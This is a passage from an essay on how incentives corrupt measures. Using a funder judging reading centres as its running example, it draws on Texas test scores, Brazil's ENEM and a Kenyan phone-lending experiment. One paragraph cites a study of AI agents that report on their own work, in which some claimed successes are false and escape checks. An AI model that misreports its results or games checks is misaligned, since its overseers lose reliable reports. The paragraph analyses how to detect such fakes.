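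The evidence from Texas is more detailed. Students there had to pass the state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), to graduate from high school. The state and its districts also used the scores in judging teachers and principals, and sometimes in setting their pay. Scores rose so much that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared these gains with the state's results on NAEP. To put the two tests on one scale, they divided each gain by the standard deviation of the scores.

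In fourth-grade reading between 1994 and 1998, white pupils gained 0.13 standard deviations on NAEP and pupils of colour gained 0.15. Gains on the state test were roughly two to three times as large, ranging from 0.31 to 0.49 depending on the group. The NAEP reading gains were about the same as those in the rest of the country. In fourth-grade mathematics, the NAEP gains were 0.25 to 0.43, well above the national trend, but the state test still showed much larger gains. The comparison in mathematics is looser because the NAEP figures cover 1992 to 1996 and the state figures cover 1994 to 1998.

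Results from the two tests differed even more on inequality. In fourth-grade reading, the gap between black and white pupils on NAEP was one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than four years before. On the state test, the gap was about half that size and shrinking fast. An official who had only the state test would have concluded that Texas was closing the gap.

Rising averages can't show whether a test still ranks schools properly, because averages would also rise if every school gamed the test equally, and the ranking would stay the same. A smaller part of the Texas study looked at rankings directly. Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 schools a few weeks after the pupils had taken the state test. Two were from the commercial Stanford 9 series, a multiple-choice science test and a written mathematics test, and the third was a science test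 with practical experiments. They then calculated the correlations between test scores twice, once across individual pupils and once across the averages of the 20 schools.

| Pair of measures | Across pupils | Across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford science and Stanford maths | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| State maths and Stanford maths | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| State maths and Stanford science | 0.48 | −0.07 |
| State maths and state reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
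| Poverty and Stanford maths | −0.10 | −0.72 |
| Poverty and state maths | −0.08 | 0.13 |

(Poverty here means taking part in the subsidised lunch programme or, for a school, the share of pupils who do.)

Averaging scores within each school usually strengthens the correlations between tests, because individual luck cancels out. This happened among the tests that Klein and colleagues gave. But the correlation between schools' state maths scores and their scores on another maths test weeks later essentially vanished.

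A plausible explanation, based on the model, is that coaching tends to reach a whole class or school at once, so it raises the scores of all the pupils in a school without changing their order. Schools differ in how much they coach, which changes the order of schools. The correlation across pupils falls only slightly because most of the variation is within schools. On state maths, the standard deviation was 13.6 points across pupils and 3.8 across school averages. A test can therefore remain a fair guide to individual children while being useless for rewarding schools, which is how Texas was using it.

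The poverty figures also fit the model. On the state maths test, the schools with the fewest poor children and the schools with the most both did better than those in the middle. Klein and colleagues cite survey evidence that teachers in low-performing schools reported more test preparation than others. If the weakest schools coach the most, gaming is highest where the natural level is lowest, and the model predicts that a score can then lose all its meaning.

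Twenty schools from one part of Texas are weak evidence, and Klein and colleagues say they are reluctant to draw conclusions from them. If the schools were a random sample, an observed correlation of 0.02 would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.45, but not with one near 0.78. The larger worry is that the 20 schools may have been unusual in some way that nobody recorded.

The most common objection to such comparisons is that the two tests cover different things. Texas wrote its test to match its own curriculum, while NAEP follows a national panel's view of what children should know. If Texan teachers taught the Texan curriculum better, the state test would pick up some real learning that NAEP missed. Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests. They reply mainly by asking how different "reading" and "math" could be in Texas, a rhetorical question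 that is a weak answer to the objection. Some of the difference in average gains may well be real learning, and we can't tell how much from their figures.

The reply explains the results from the 20 schools much less well. Across those schools, the Stanford science and maths tests agreed closely, but the Stanford and state maths tests did not agree at all, even though two maths tests have far more content in common than a science test and a maths test. The state's maths and reading tests had a correlation of 0.85. The state maths scores in those schools seem to have reflected something specific to the state's tests more than they reflected maths.

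Two other factors probably make the gap between the tests look too small. Texas excluded more pupils with disabilities over the period and held more children back a year, which would raise its NAEP results. Some children also got nearly everything right on the state test, so their scores could hardly rise further.

Evidence from elsewhere supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) cites Jacob's 2005 study of Chicago alongside the Texas study for the finding that gains on a rewarded test do not always carry over to an unrewarded one. "Not always" is fair, given Kentucky's reading scores and fourth-grade maths in Texas.

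### An exam that got better under pressure

Reyes and colleagues found a case in which higher stakes improved a test. Brazil's government originally used the ENEM, a national exam for school leavers, to measure the quality of high schools, and little depended on it for the pupils. Between 2009 and 2017 the federal universities, which are free and highly selective, switched one after another from their own entrance exams to the ENEM. Most Brazilians study close to home, so the exam became important to pupils in some states years earlier than in others.

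This let the researchers study the same exam under different stakes. Among pupils who would probably have sat the exam anyway, they compared the change in states whose universities had just adopted it with the change over the same years in states whose universities had not. They then followed the pupils through university records.

In Brazil, higher stakes widened the score gap between private-school and public-school pupils by about 10 per cent, because private-school pupils' scores rose. The rise was especially large at private schools that build their teaching around exam preparation. So far, these results seem to fit the model, with better-resourced pupils using their resources to raise their scores.

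But the scores also became better at predicting who would stay at university and graduate. The correlations rose by 10 to 30 per cent depending on the outcome, so a correlation of 0.30 would become 0.33 to 0.39. The improvement also appeared among students on the same degree course, which makes it unlikely that high scorers did better only because their scores got them into better courses. The results for later earnings were inconclusive because the students had not been working long enough. The study is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed when it came out, but its design is much stronger than a comparison of two different tests.

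Frankel and Kartik's result still holds, because it says only that higher stakes make a score less informative about the natural level. They also note that a college might care about the ability to study for a test as well. A pupil who prepares hard for an entrance exam may also prepare hard for university exams. If success at university depends equally on natural level and on what the model calls gaming ability, the score accounts for only 50% of the variation in success at zero stakes. That share rises to 90% at stakes of 0.5 and 100% at stakes of 1, then falls to 90% at stakes of 2, where gaming ability affects the score more than natural level does.

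Reyes and colleagues examined individual questions to see how pupils had prepared. Private-school pupils had improved across a wide range of skills in the school and university curriculum, and they tended to improve most in the skills that best predicted success at university. A few narrow tricks would be unlikely to produce this pattern. A good part of the gain was therefore real improvement in skill, even though the pupils were preparing to raise their scores.

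So the funder should ask whether it wants the trait that raises scores under pressure. A university that admits a student who crammed hard gets a hard-working student. But a reading centre's skill at coaching stays with its staff, and the children benefit only from whatever they learned. A well-organised centre will probably be good at both coaching and teaching. Even so, the reading centres are more like the Texan schools than the Brazilian school leavers, and the funder should expect high stakes to do more harm than good.

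Brazil is also a real case of an added observer, because universities began to rely on a score that the government already used to judge schools. Reyes and colleagues measured an improvement for the universities, but the exam may have become better or worse as a measure of school quality. A parent could easily be wrong to take the 10 per cent wider gap in favour of private schools as a sign that those schools' teaching had improved.

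### When the test does not matter enough

A drawback of low stakes is that people may not try. A child who knows a test doesn't count may guess the last ten answers, and the score will then understate what the child can do, even though no one has gamed the test.

An earlier draft of the Brazilian paper, *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2023), cites research, including a 2019 study by Gneezy and others, which finds that effort and motivation affect results on mentally demanding tasks. Low effort may explain part of what happened in Brazil. If some pupils made little effort while the exam meant little to them and began to try once a university place depended on it, scores would become more informative without any change in what the pupils knew. The large rises at exam-focused schools suggest that preparation mattered too, but the two explanations are difficult to separate.

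Low effort, like gaming, distorts a ranking when it affects some pupils more than others. If every child loses five points to boredom, the order stays the same. Klein and colleagues use a similar argument to defend NAEP, which brings pupils no reward. They accept that pupils may try less hard on it, but argue that the shortfall should be about the same each year and so should not distort the gains. This is reasonable for a trend over four years. It is less safe for the 20 schools, because pupils in poorer schools may have made less effort on all three of the extra tests. Those tests would then agree with one another and with poverty because of differences in effort rather than in learning. The effect would have to be very large to explain the whole pattern, but it could explain some of it.

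Adding effort to the model shows what this means for the level of stakes. Let the score be the child's real reading skill, plus gaming, minus a shortfall from not trying. Assume the shortfall is unrelated to everything else and varies between centres with a standard deviation of 0.1/s, which shrinks as the stakes rise. The 0.1 is invented, so only the shape of the result matters.

| Stakes | Variance from gaming | Variance from low effort | Share of scores that reflects skill |
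|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The best level here is about 0.3, and a test that hardly matters is as bad as one that matters three times as much as it should. If children habitually put in more effort than this, the best level would be lower. In either case, it is above zero and well below the point where gaming takes over. The exact level makes little difference within a fairly wide range around the best one, so the funder does not need to measure the stakes precisely.

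The funder can do better still by setting different stakes for the children, who need to try, and the centre's staff, who have the means to cheat. If the children face stakes of 0.5 and the staff face stakes of only 0.1, the variance from low effort is 0.04, the variance from gaming is 0.01, and the share of variance that reflects skill rises to 0.95. A small prize for children who take part seriously, or a visiting tester who makes the test feel important, might achieve something like this. Klein and colleagues recommend a related separation for schools, with one set of tests for decisions about individual students and another for decisions about teachers and schools. Outsiders would give the second set to a sample of pupils.

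The funder could lower the stakes for staff at little cost by using the score to decide which centres get a visit or extra training, keeping the results out of the newspapers, and not tying anyone's pay to them. But it can't always keep the stakes low. If it has money for only 60 of the 100 centres, the other 40 will close and their staff will lose their jobs, however gently the funder describes the scoring. The amount of faking will then depend mostly on how much money or effort it takes.

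## Judging how hard the measure is to game

A funder that can't lower the stakes can still look for a test that is hard to fake. It should compare how hard it is for a centre to raise its score by faking with how hard it is to raise it by teaching better, because a centre under pressure will do more of whichever is easier. It should make this comparison for the centres that are best at gaming, since they are most likely to be among its winners.

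### The price of a faked point and a real one

Suppose a centre can raise its average score by a point by spending £400 on extra lessons. It could instead spend £50 drilling the children in the test's format, which teaches them nothing else. A member of staff could also correct the answer sheets after hours. That takes £20 worth of time and carries a 1 per cent chance of losing a £30,000 job, so the expected cost is about £320 for somebody with no scruples.

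A measure is only as hard to game as its cheapest gaming route, at least until that route can't raise the score any further. If the funder sends an invigilator who raises the chance of detection to 10 per cent, the cost of correcting the answers rises to about £3,020. This achieves little while drilling costs £50, because anyone looking for the cheapest way to raise the score would already have chosen drilling.

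In Frankel and Kartik's model, each faked point is harder to produce than the last, and we can assume the same of real points. Suppose every centre makes one point of real improvement for each unit of stakes. Elm Street, with a gaming ability of 0.5, then adds half a faked point for each real one, so two thirds of its rise is real. Harbour Road, with a gaming ability of 2, adds two faked points for each real one, so one third of its rise is real. Doubling the stakes doubles both the real and the faked points, which makes the rise larger without changing the share that is real. That share depends on how hard it is to fake a point compared with making a real one.

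To find out how hard the test is to fake, the funder would learn more from a former test-writer, or from someone a centre once dismissed for cheating, than from a typical head of centre. A typical head will describe a typical centre, but in the earlier model of 100 centres, the ten top scorers at stakes of 1 are as far above average in gaming ability as in natural level. At stakes of 2, they are twice as far above average in gaming ability as in natural level.

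### When a high score costs the better centre less

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how a measure can stay reliable even when people will put a lot of money or effort into doing well on it. In his example, employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if abler people find studying easier, they will do more of it. Employers can then learn something about ability from a degree, even if the courses taught nothing useful. This requires that improving the signal be easier for people who have more of the quality being measured, which economists call the single-crossing condition.

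Suppose the funder gives £10,000 to any centre that raises its score by a set number of points. Each point costs a good centre £1,000 and a weak one £2,000. If the funder asks for seven points, a good centre spends £7,000 and gains £3,000, while a weak one would have to spend £14,000 and doesn't try. Any requirement between five and ten points separates good centres from weak ones.

If the grant is £100,000, a requirement between 50 and 100 points separates good centres from weak ones just as well, so high stakes need not ruin a measure that meets Spence's condition. But the funder has to raise the requirement as the grant grows, and a real test may not let scores rise that far. If scores can rise by only 40 points, the weak centre can reach the top for £80,000, which is less than the grant, so it will. With the larger grant, each good centre also spends more than £50,000 on proving itself,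 and if the points come from drilling, the children gain nothing from that spending.

Harbour Road, another centre, teaches badly, but its manager used to write test questions, so a point costs it only £500. It can profitably clear any bar below 20 points, while a good honest centre gives up at ten. Any bar low enough for the good centre also lets Harbour Road in, and at 12 points only Harbour Road gets in. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) explain in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that Spence's condition fails when people differ in how easily they can game the measure as well as in the quality being measured. A high score may then come from either high quality or easy gaming.

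The condition probably holds fairly well for the Brazilian school leavers, since whatever makes it easier to prepare for an entrance exam also makes university work easier. It is less certain for reading centres, because having a friend on the examining board makes it easier to cheat but not to teach.

Biologists distinguish costly signals from indices. An animal could fake a costly signal if it accepted the sacrifice involved, but an index depends physically on the quality it indicates, so a weak animal can't produce it however hard it tries. A red deer stag's roar is an index of size because a bigger stag has a longer vocal tract, which gives its roar lower resonances. Stags exaggerate their size by pulling the voice box down the neck as they roar, but the breastbone limits how far it can go. Since all stags pull it down about that far, their roars still rank them roughly by size. Scores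 similarly still rank centres if they all game equally.

Institutions have few true indices, meaning measures that can't be faked, because somebody usually has to record the number and could record a false one. Asking a child to read an unfamiliar page aloud to a visitor comes close, since a child who can't read can't do it. A score that the centre reports for the same child is far easier to fake.

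### What it cost Kenyans to change how they used their phones

Most claims about how hard a measure is to game are guesses, but Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured the difficulty in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They built a smartphone app with the Busara Center in Nairobi, and 1,557 people took part. The app imitated those of Kenyan lenders, which base the size of a loan on how the applicant uses their phone. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to their predicted income, intelligence or some other trait. The trait was the goal, and calls, texts and other phone habits were the proxies.

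In some weeks the app offered no reward, which showed how each person normally behaved. In other weeks it offered a random reward for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A behaviour was easy to game if a small reward changed it a lot.

People responded roughly in proportion to the reward, as the model in the previous section assumes, though they seemed to respond less to penalties. The researchers could therefore describe each behaviour by a single cost, c. A reward of β cents per action adds about β/c actions a week for a typical person.

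| Behaviour | Estimated cost, c | Extra per week for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different person who texts you | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Second added to the average evening call | 19,761 | almost none |

Texts were easier to change than calls, and making calls was easier than getting other people to make them. Averages and measures of day-to-day variation tended to be harder to change than simple counts. The highest cost estimates are less reliable than they look because the estimation method deliberately pushes uncertain costs upwards. A very high estimate mostly means that the researchers detected little response. The units also differ, and adding a second to the average call is a bigger change than sending one extra text. A funder comparing measures would do better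 to compare the cost of moving someone from the middle of the ranking to the top on each one.

People also differed in gaming ability. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9 per cent easier than the rest, so an outsider would have had trouble picking out the best gamers. The behaviours that were easiest to change on average also varied most in how easily different people could change them. This makes measures based on them especially bad for ranking people, because the order is distorted when some people game more than others.

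The researchers then tested two kinds of prediction rule. The standard rule gave weight to whatever best predicted the trait when nobody was gaming. The adjusted rule chose its weights by predicting how people would respond to them:

choose α and β to minimise the average of (y − α − β(x + γβ/c))²

Here y is what the person ought to receive, x is the natural level of the behaviour, γ is gaming ability and α is a fixed payment. The standard rule leaves out γβ/c, the part that people add by gaming. For income, the standard rule paid 0.625 cents for each call made and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The adjusted rule cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents but barely changed the payment for calls. Given the estimated costs, a typical person would send about 3 fewer texts a week under the adjusted rule, compared with about 11 fewer under the standard rule.

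In the last stage, the app told people they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. Some saw only that message, while others also saw the exact rule and a calculator for trying out different numbers of calls and texts. The table gives the typical payment error across all the traits, in dollars.

| Conditions | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
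|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 per cent. Replacing the hidden standard rule with a disclosed adjusted rule raised error by 9.3 per cent. Compared with its own hidden version, the disclosed adjusted rule had about 11 per cent more error. An earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), put the losses at 17 per cent for the standard rule and 6 per cent for the adjusted rule. The newer figures are worse for both rules, but the adjusted rule still loses less.

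With the rules disclosed, the adjusted rule's error was 11 per cent lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the gap was 5 per cent and could easily be chance. The other traits included how many texts people had sent or received at the start. A rule would naturally predict this from texting, the easiest behaviour to change, so those traits may account for much of the overall loss.

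Phone use was also a poor measure of income, explaining under 3 per cent of the variation even when nobody gamed it. Paying everyone the same amount would have increased the error by only about 1 per cent. Phone use therefore fails the first of the funder's six questions, and the experiment is not a reason for lenders to use it. The experiment is still good evidence on how hard phone use is to game, because the researchers set the rewards at random and then tested the rules on people who were trying to beat them.

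The evidence also suggests that differences in people's ability to game a measure cause most of the harm. When Björkegren and colleagues left unexplained differences between people out of their model, it ranked the disclosed rules by accuracy no better than a model with no gaming. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulated cases in which the people a rule was meant to reward found gaming easier or harder than others did. The standard rule had a squared error of 24.6 before anyone gamed it. The error fell to 20.5 when those people found gaming easier, because gaming then helped identify them, and rose to 80.1 when they found it harder.

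The funder can't run an experiment like this for every test, but rougher methods may be good enough. The researchers asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to guess how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. One online worker noticed that if the app paid by the second, two friends could leave a call open all day. The table compares the model's predicted errors, in dollars, for disclosed rules built in different ways.

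| How the rule was built | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 3.88 | 4.99 |
| Standard rule, using only the dearer half of behaviours | 3.60 | 4.99 |
| Adjusted using the guessed costs | 3.64 | 4.99 |
| Adjusted using the measured costs | 3.59 | 4.98 |

For income, dropping the behaviours that were easiest to game achieved almost all of the predicted gain, and even bad guesses achieved about four fifths of it. For intelligence, hardly anything made a difference. These are simulations, and they overstate the result in the last row because the same measurements of how hard each behaviour is to game produced both the rule and the forecast. The model also tended to exaggerate how badly standard rules would do. Still, a funder that asks a few experienced teachers how they would push up a score, and drops whatever they find easiest, may not lose much by stopping there.

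### Costs that change

How hard a measure is to game often depends on how it is collected. A family can easily claim not to own a television if nobody checks. Björkegren and colleagues cite research in Indonesia which found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer.

China made its air-pollution data harder to fake when it automated its monitors. Local officials look better when reported pollution is low, and before automation they had more chances to adjust the numbers. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found that reported pollution jumped when cities switched to automatic monitors. Switching monitors doesn't make the air dirtier, so the earlier figures had been too low, unless the old and new instruments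 read differently. Automation only prevents tampering by the person recording the number. An official could still lower the reading by spraying water near the monitor, which would clean the air only there.

By contrast, language models have made written job applications easier to game. Tailoring a letter to a particular job used to take time, though presumably less for a capable applicant who understood the work. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied a large online marketplace for freelancers and found that before language models became available, employers were willing to pay more for workers who sent tailored applications, but afterwards they were not. Their model of the market suggests that if written applications stop revealing ability, employers hire the most able workers less often and the least able more often.

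This is worse than everyone gaming equally, which would leave the ranking intact. A letter written by a language model may contain almost nothing of the applicant's own, so employers have little to rank by. Spence's condition requires that good letters be harder for bad applicants to produce than for good ones, and language models shrank that difference by making good letters easy for everybody. An employer who found in 2021 that good letters were hard to fake would have been right, but would have needed to check again two years later.

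### Secrecy

A funder can make gaming harder by not telling the centres how it calculates the score. This worked well in Kenya for a week at a time. People who knew only that the app was looking for high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though the changes were small enough to be due to chance. Across all the rules, 39 per cent of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when the rule was hidden and 75 per cent when it was disclosed. When hidden, the standard rule did nearly as well as it had without rewards, and adjusting it for gaming made no clear difference.

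But those participants had little time to learn. The researchers never gave anyone a hidden rule after showing them the disclosed one for the same trait, so they measured the effect of secrecy only before people had learned about the rule. Real lenders face people who will spend longer working it out. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who spent months working out a phone lender's rule with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

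Gamers need to work out a secret only once, and they can share the cost. If it takes £5,000 of effort to discover how the funder marks the test, 20 centres that split the cost pay £250 each, and the following year they pay nothing. The secret may also leak unevenly. If every centre knows it, their scores rise together to the extent that they are equally good at using it. If only the well-connected centres know it, they can game the test better than the others, and the ranking may end up worse than if the funder had published everything.

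Keeping a formula secret may not prevent gaming, because insiders can learn it. Colombia used a formula to decide which households could get benefits. After local officials learned it, the resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget, according to research by Camacho and Conover cited by Björkegren and colleagues. Some organisations also can't rely on secrecy because European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them.

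Companies that keep a rule secret often also refit it to recent data. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, half the people found gaming ten times easier than the other half. The standard rule's squared error was 0.25 before anyone responded to it and about 4,200 afterwards. Refitting it to the gamed data lowered the error to about 1,500, but the next refit raised it back to 4,200, because each new rule put its weight on whatever people had just stopped gaming. When each refit used all the past data, the error settled at 7.2. The adjusted rule had an error of 6.9 from the start, though it would have been much worse than the standard rule if nobody had gamed it.

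The simulation uses extreme numbers for illustration. With the costs measured in Kenya, refitting came close to the adjusted rule after about four rounds and then got worse again. Each round also requires finding out what the right decisions would have been, which can take years. Secrecy is therefore most useful for delaying gaming, and the funder should plan for when the centres learn the rule.

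### When effort on the measure is welcome

A funder wants centres to respond to a measure by teaching better, so not every response is a threat. If the easiest way to raise the score also advances the goal, the funder can publish the test and encourage all centres to work at it.

Suppose the test asks children to read 20 words from a list of 200. Memorising the list is quicker than learning to read, so an anxious centre will teach the list. If the 20 words come from a list of 20,000, memorising them would take far longer than learning the sounds letters make, and the centre may as well teach reading. The funder can hand out the longer list without much worry, because it makes memorising slower while learning to read takes no longer than before.

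Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, work out when a rule can get people to put effort into improvement instead of gaming. They prove that if any reasonable rule can do this, a linear one can too. So if no weighted sum of the existing measures makes teaching worthwhile compared with drilling, the funder shouldn't expect a more complex formula to do so. The funder needs to measure something else or make drilling harder.

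A measure can predict a goal well without helping to cause it. For instance, a funder may be able to use the number of books in a child's home to identify which children need help, as long as nobody has a reason to change the number. Using only measures that help to cause the goal would ensure that raising the measure does some good, but it would exclude useful predictors like this one.

The same action can be gaming or improvement depending on what happens next. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed the hope of a larger digital loan among their top five reasons for saving in their mobile money accounts. Building up savings makes borrowers better able to repay if they leave the money there, whereas making extra phone calls to impress a lender doesn't. A lender can encourage saving by rewarding a balance held for six months. Checking the balance on a single day may only encourage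 people to borrow money the night before.

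## Choosing cross-checks that cannot all be gamed the same way

Most ways of faking results raise some measures and leave others unchanged. Drilling children in the format of a written test does little to help them read an unfamiliar page aloud to a visitor. A funder can therefore make faking less rewarding by scoring centres on several measures, even if each is easy to fake on its own. How much this helps depends on how many different things a centre has to fake.

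### Four measures instead of one

Suppose the funder judges each centre by the average of four measures:

- a written test that the centre gives;
- a page that some of the children read aloud to a visitor;
- ratings of the children's reading by their school teachers;
- the children's results on their schools' own reading tests.

Each measure has a weight of 1/4. To keep the sums simple, we ignore ordinary error, so all four measures would show a centre's natural level exactly if nobody gamed them. We set the stakes and the manipulability to 1, and assume that gaming ability on each measure has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the natural level.

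*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) analyses scores like this one, with credit scores as the main example. In the model, people game each measure in proportion to that measure's weight and their ability to game it, for the same reason as with a single test.

With a weight of 1/4, a faked point brings in a quarter of what it would if that measure were the whole score, so the centre fakes a quarter as many. Those points then count for only a quarter in the average. Gaming one measure therefore adds γ/16 to the overall score, and gaming all four adds

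(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + γ₄)/16

If each centre is equally good at gaming all four, this comes to γ/4. Its variance is 1/16, and informativeness is 1/(1 + 1/16), or 0.94. If the four abilities are unrelated, a centre that is good at gaming one measure is often bad at gaming another, so the differences partly cancel. The variance then falls to 4/256, or 1/64, and informativeness rises to 0.985. A single test at the same stakes had an informativeness of 0.50.

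Now suppose that a centre can drop its weakest readers shortly before the measurements. No child reads any better, but the centre's average rises on the written test, the visitor's assessment, the teachers' ratings and the school tests. Each point gained this way adds a full point to the overall score, as it would with a single test, so the centre games just as much and informativeness returns to 0.50.

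| Stakes | One measure, or four with one shared route | Four separate routes, equal ability on each | Four separate routes, unrelated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.985 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The funder should count gaming routes rather than measures. Four measures that share two routes, two measures to each, are no more informative than two measures with separate routes. Informativeness is 0.89 in both cases if the abilities to use the two routes are unrelated. But it matters little whether the same centres are good at gaming every measure. Ball thinks it natural to treat gaming ability as partly general, such as willingness to cheat, and partly specific to each measure, such as knowing someone who writes the test. If that gives the abilities to game four measures a correlation of 0.5 with one another,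 informativeness is 0.96.

Separate routes also help when the worst centres are the best at gaming. With a single test at stakes of 1, a correlation of −0.5 between natural level and gaming ability halves informativeness to 0.25. Informativeness stays at 0.94 with four separate routes, if each centre is equally able to game all four, because so little gaming remains to distort the ranking.

Averaging several measures also reduces ordinary error if their errors are unrelated. For example, the average of four measures, each with an error variance of 0.4, would have an error variance of 0.1. Partly for this reason, Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining proxies might be key to easing Goodhart's law, but they leave the question to future work.

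### When the costs are not separate or do not rise

These figures rely on Ball's assumptions that each measure has its own cost of gaming and that this cost rises with every faked point, but either assumption could be wrong.

Suppose instead that every faked point costs £30 until the centre can fake no more, and that a point on a single test is worth £100 to the centre. The centre will fake as many points as it can. If the funder splits the score equally into four measures, a point on each is worth £25 and the centre stops faking. But if the funder then doubles the grant, a point on each is worth £50 and the centre fakes all four to the limit. Splitting the score no longer deters faking, but it still helps if each centre's limits on the four measures are unrelated, because averaging them cuts their variance to a quarter. If the limits have a variance of 1, informativeness is 0.80 when they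 are unrelated, but 0.50 again when each centre has the same limit on all four.

Faking one measure can make the next harder or easier to fake. It becomes harder if the same manager has to do all the faking in the evenings. In the extreme case, where the effort depends only on the total number of faked points, a centre fakes γ/4 points across all measures, which add only γ/16 to its score. Informativeness is then 0.996, higher than when each measure takes separate effort to fake.

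But a manager who has persuaded staff to falsify one record will probably find it easier to have them falsify a second. If faking all four measures is no harder than faking one, the four together are no more reliable than one. A funder that knows a centre has cheated on one measure should therefore be cautious about trusting the other three.

### The chance of catching a fake

A cross-check can expose a fake as well as dilute it. If K independent checks each catch a given fake with probability q, they all miss it with probability (1−q)^K. Four such checks that each catch half of all fakes would together miss about 6 per cent. A single check would have to catch about 94 per cent to do as well, and four mediocre checks may be much easier for a funder to find.

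*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) derives the same formula for AI agents that report on their own work, and allows the checks to differ in strength. It treats the result as an upper limit on the share of claimed successes that are false. That limit can fail, because the formula gives only the chance that a given fake escapes the checks. If every centre faked its score, four checks would remove most of the scores, but all the remaining ones would be fake. To estimate the share of surviving scores that are fake, the funder also needs some idea of how many centres are faking.

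Su assumes that the checks are independent, but if they all miss the same fakes, most of the benefit of using several can be lost. Suppose one fake in five is of a kind that none of the checks can detect, such as dropping weak readers. Each check still catches half of all fakes, because it catches 62.5 per cent of the others.

| Number of checks | Fakes that escape if the checks are independent | Fakes that escape with a shared blind spot |
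|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 4 | 6% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% |

Testing the checks one at a time would show no difference between the two columns. When checks share a blind spot, adding more soon stops helping. The problem will probably get worse over time because centres choose how to cheat. Once they learn that dropping weak readers works, more than one in five fakes will use that method.

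Extra checks also produce more false alarms. If each of four independent checks wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest centres, about 19 per cent of honest centres will fail at least one.

### Independent methods in psychology and philosophy

Donald Campbell, who later formulated the law about corrupted indicators, and the psychologist Donald Fiske pointed out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) that two psychological measures may agree only because they use the same method. For instance, two questionnaires about different traits may agree because some people give flattering answers to any question about themselves.

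They proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in a table. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, and should agree more closely than measures of different traits by the same method. The Texas state test failed badly by this standard. Schools' maths scores on it correlated closely with their reading scores on it, but hardly at all with their scores on another maths test.

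The funder could do something similar by testing reading and arithmetic, each on paper and in front of a visitor. If the written reading scores correlate more strongly with the written arithmetic scores than with the scores for reading aloud, the paper test probably reflects skill at written tests, or coaching for them.

The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to science in general in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). He argued that we have good reason to believe something is real when we can detect it in several independent ways, because they are unlikely to all go wrong and still agree. For example, we can both see and touch a table, and most things that distort our sight don't affect our touch.

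Wimsatt also warned that methods can look independent when they are not. Biologists had built mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits that help a group at the expense of its members. Most of them predicted that group selection would be weak. But the biologist Michael Wade found that the models shared simplifying assumptions unfavourable to group selection, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

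The main objection to arguments of this kind is that people assume independence far more often than they show it. Agreement between two measures can't show that they are independent. Suppose that two reading measures have a correlation of 0.8. Real reading skill might account for 80 per cent of the variance in each, with no shared error. Or it might account for 40 per cent, while coaching that raises both measures accounts for another 40. The correlation would be the same, and only someone who measures reading directly could tell which was true. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga adds, in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009), that the results of different methods often conflict, and that the idea of robustness then gives little guidance.

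I think the funder has to argue that the measures are independent based on how each one works: who records it, what could distort it and who would gain. That argument is sometimes very strong, as it is for measurements taken from space.

### Night lights and official growth figures

Governments like to report high economic growth, and those that control their own statisticians can exaggerate it. Satellite records of light at night provide a cross-check, because places become brighter as their economies grow. It is far harder for a government to alter what a foreign satellite records than to alter its own growth figures.

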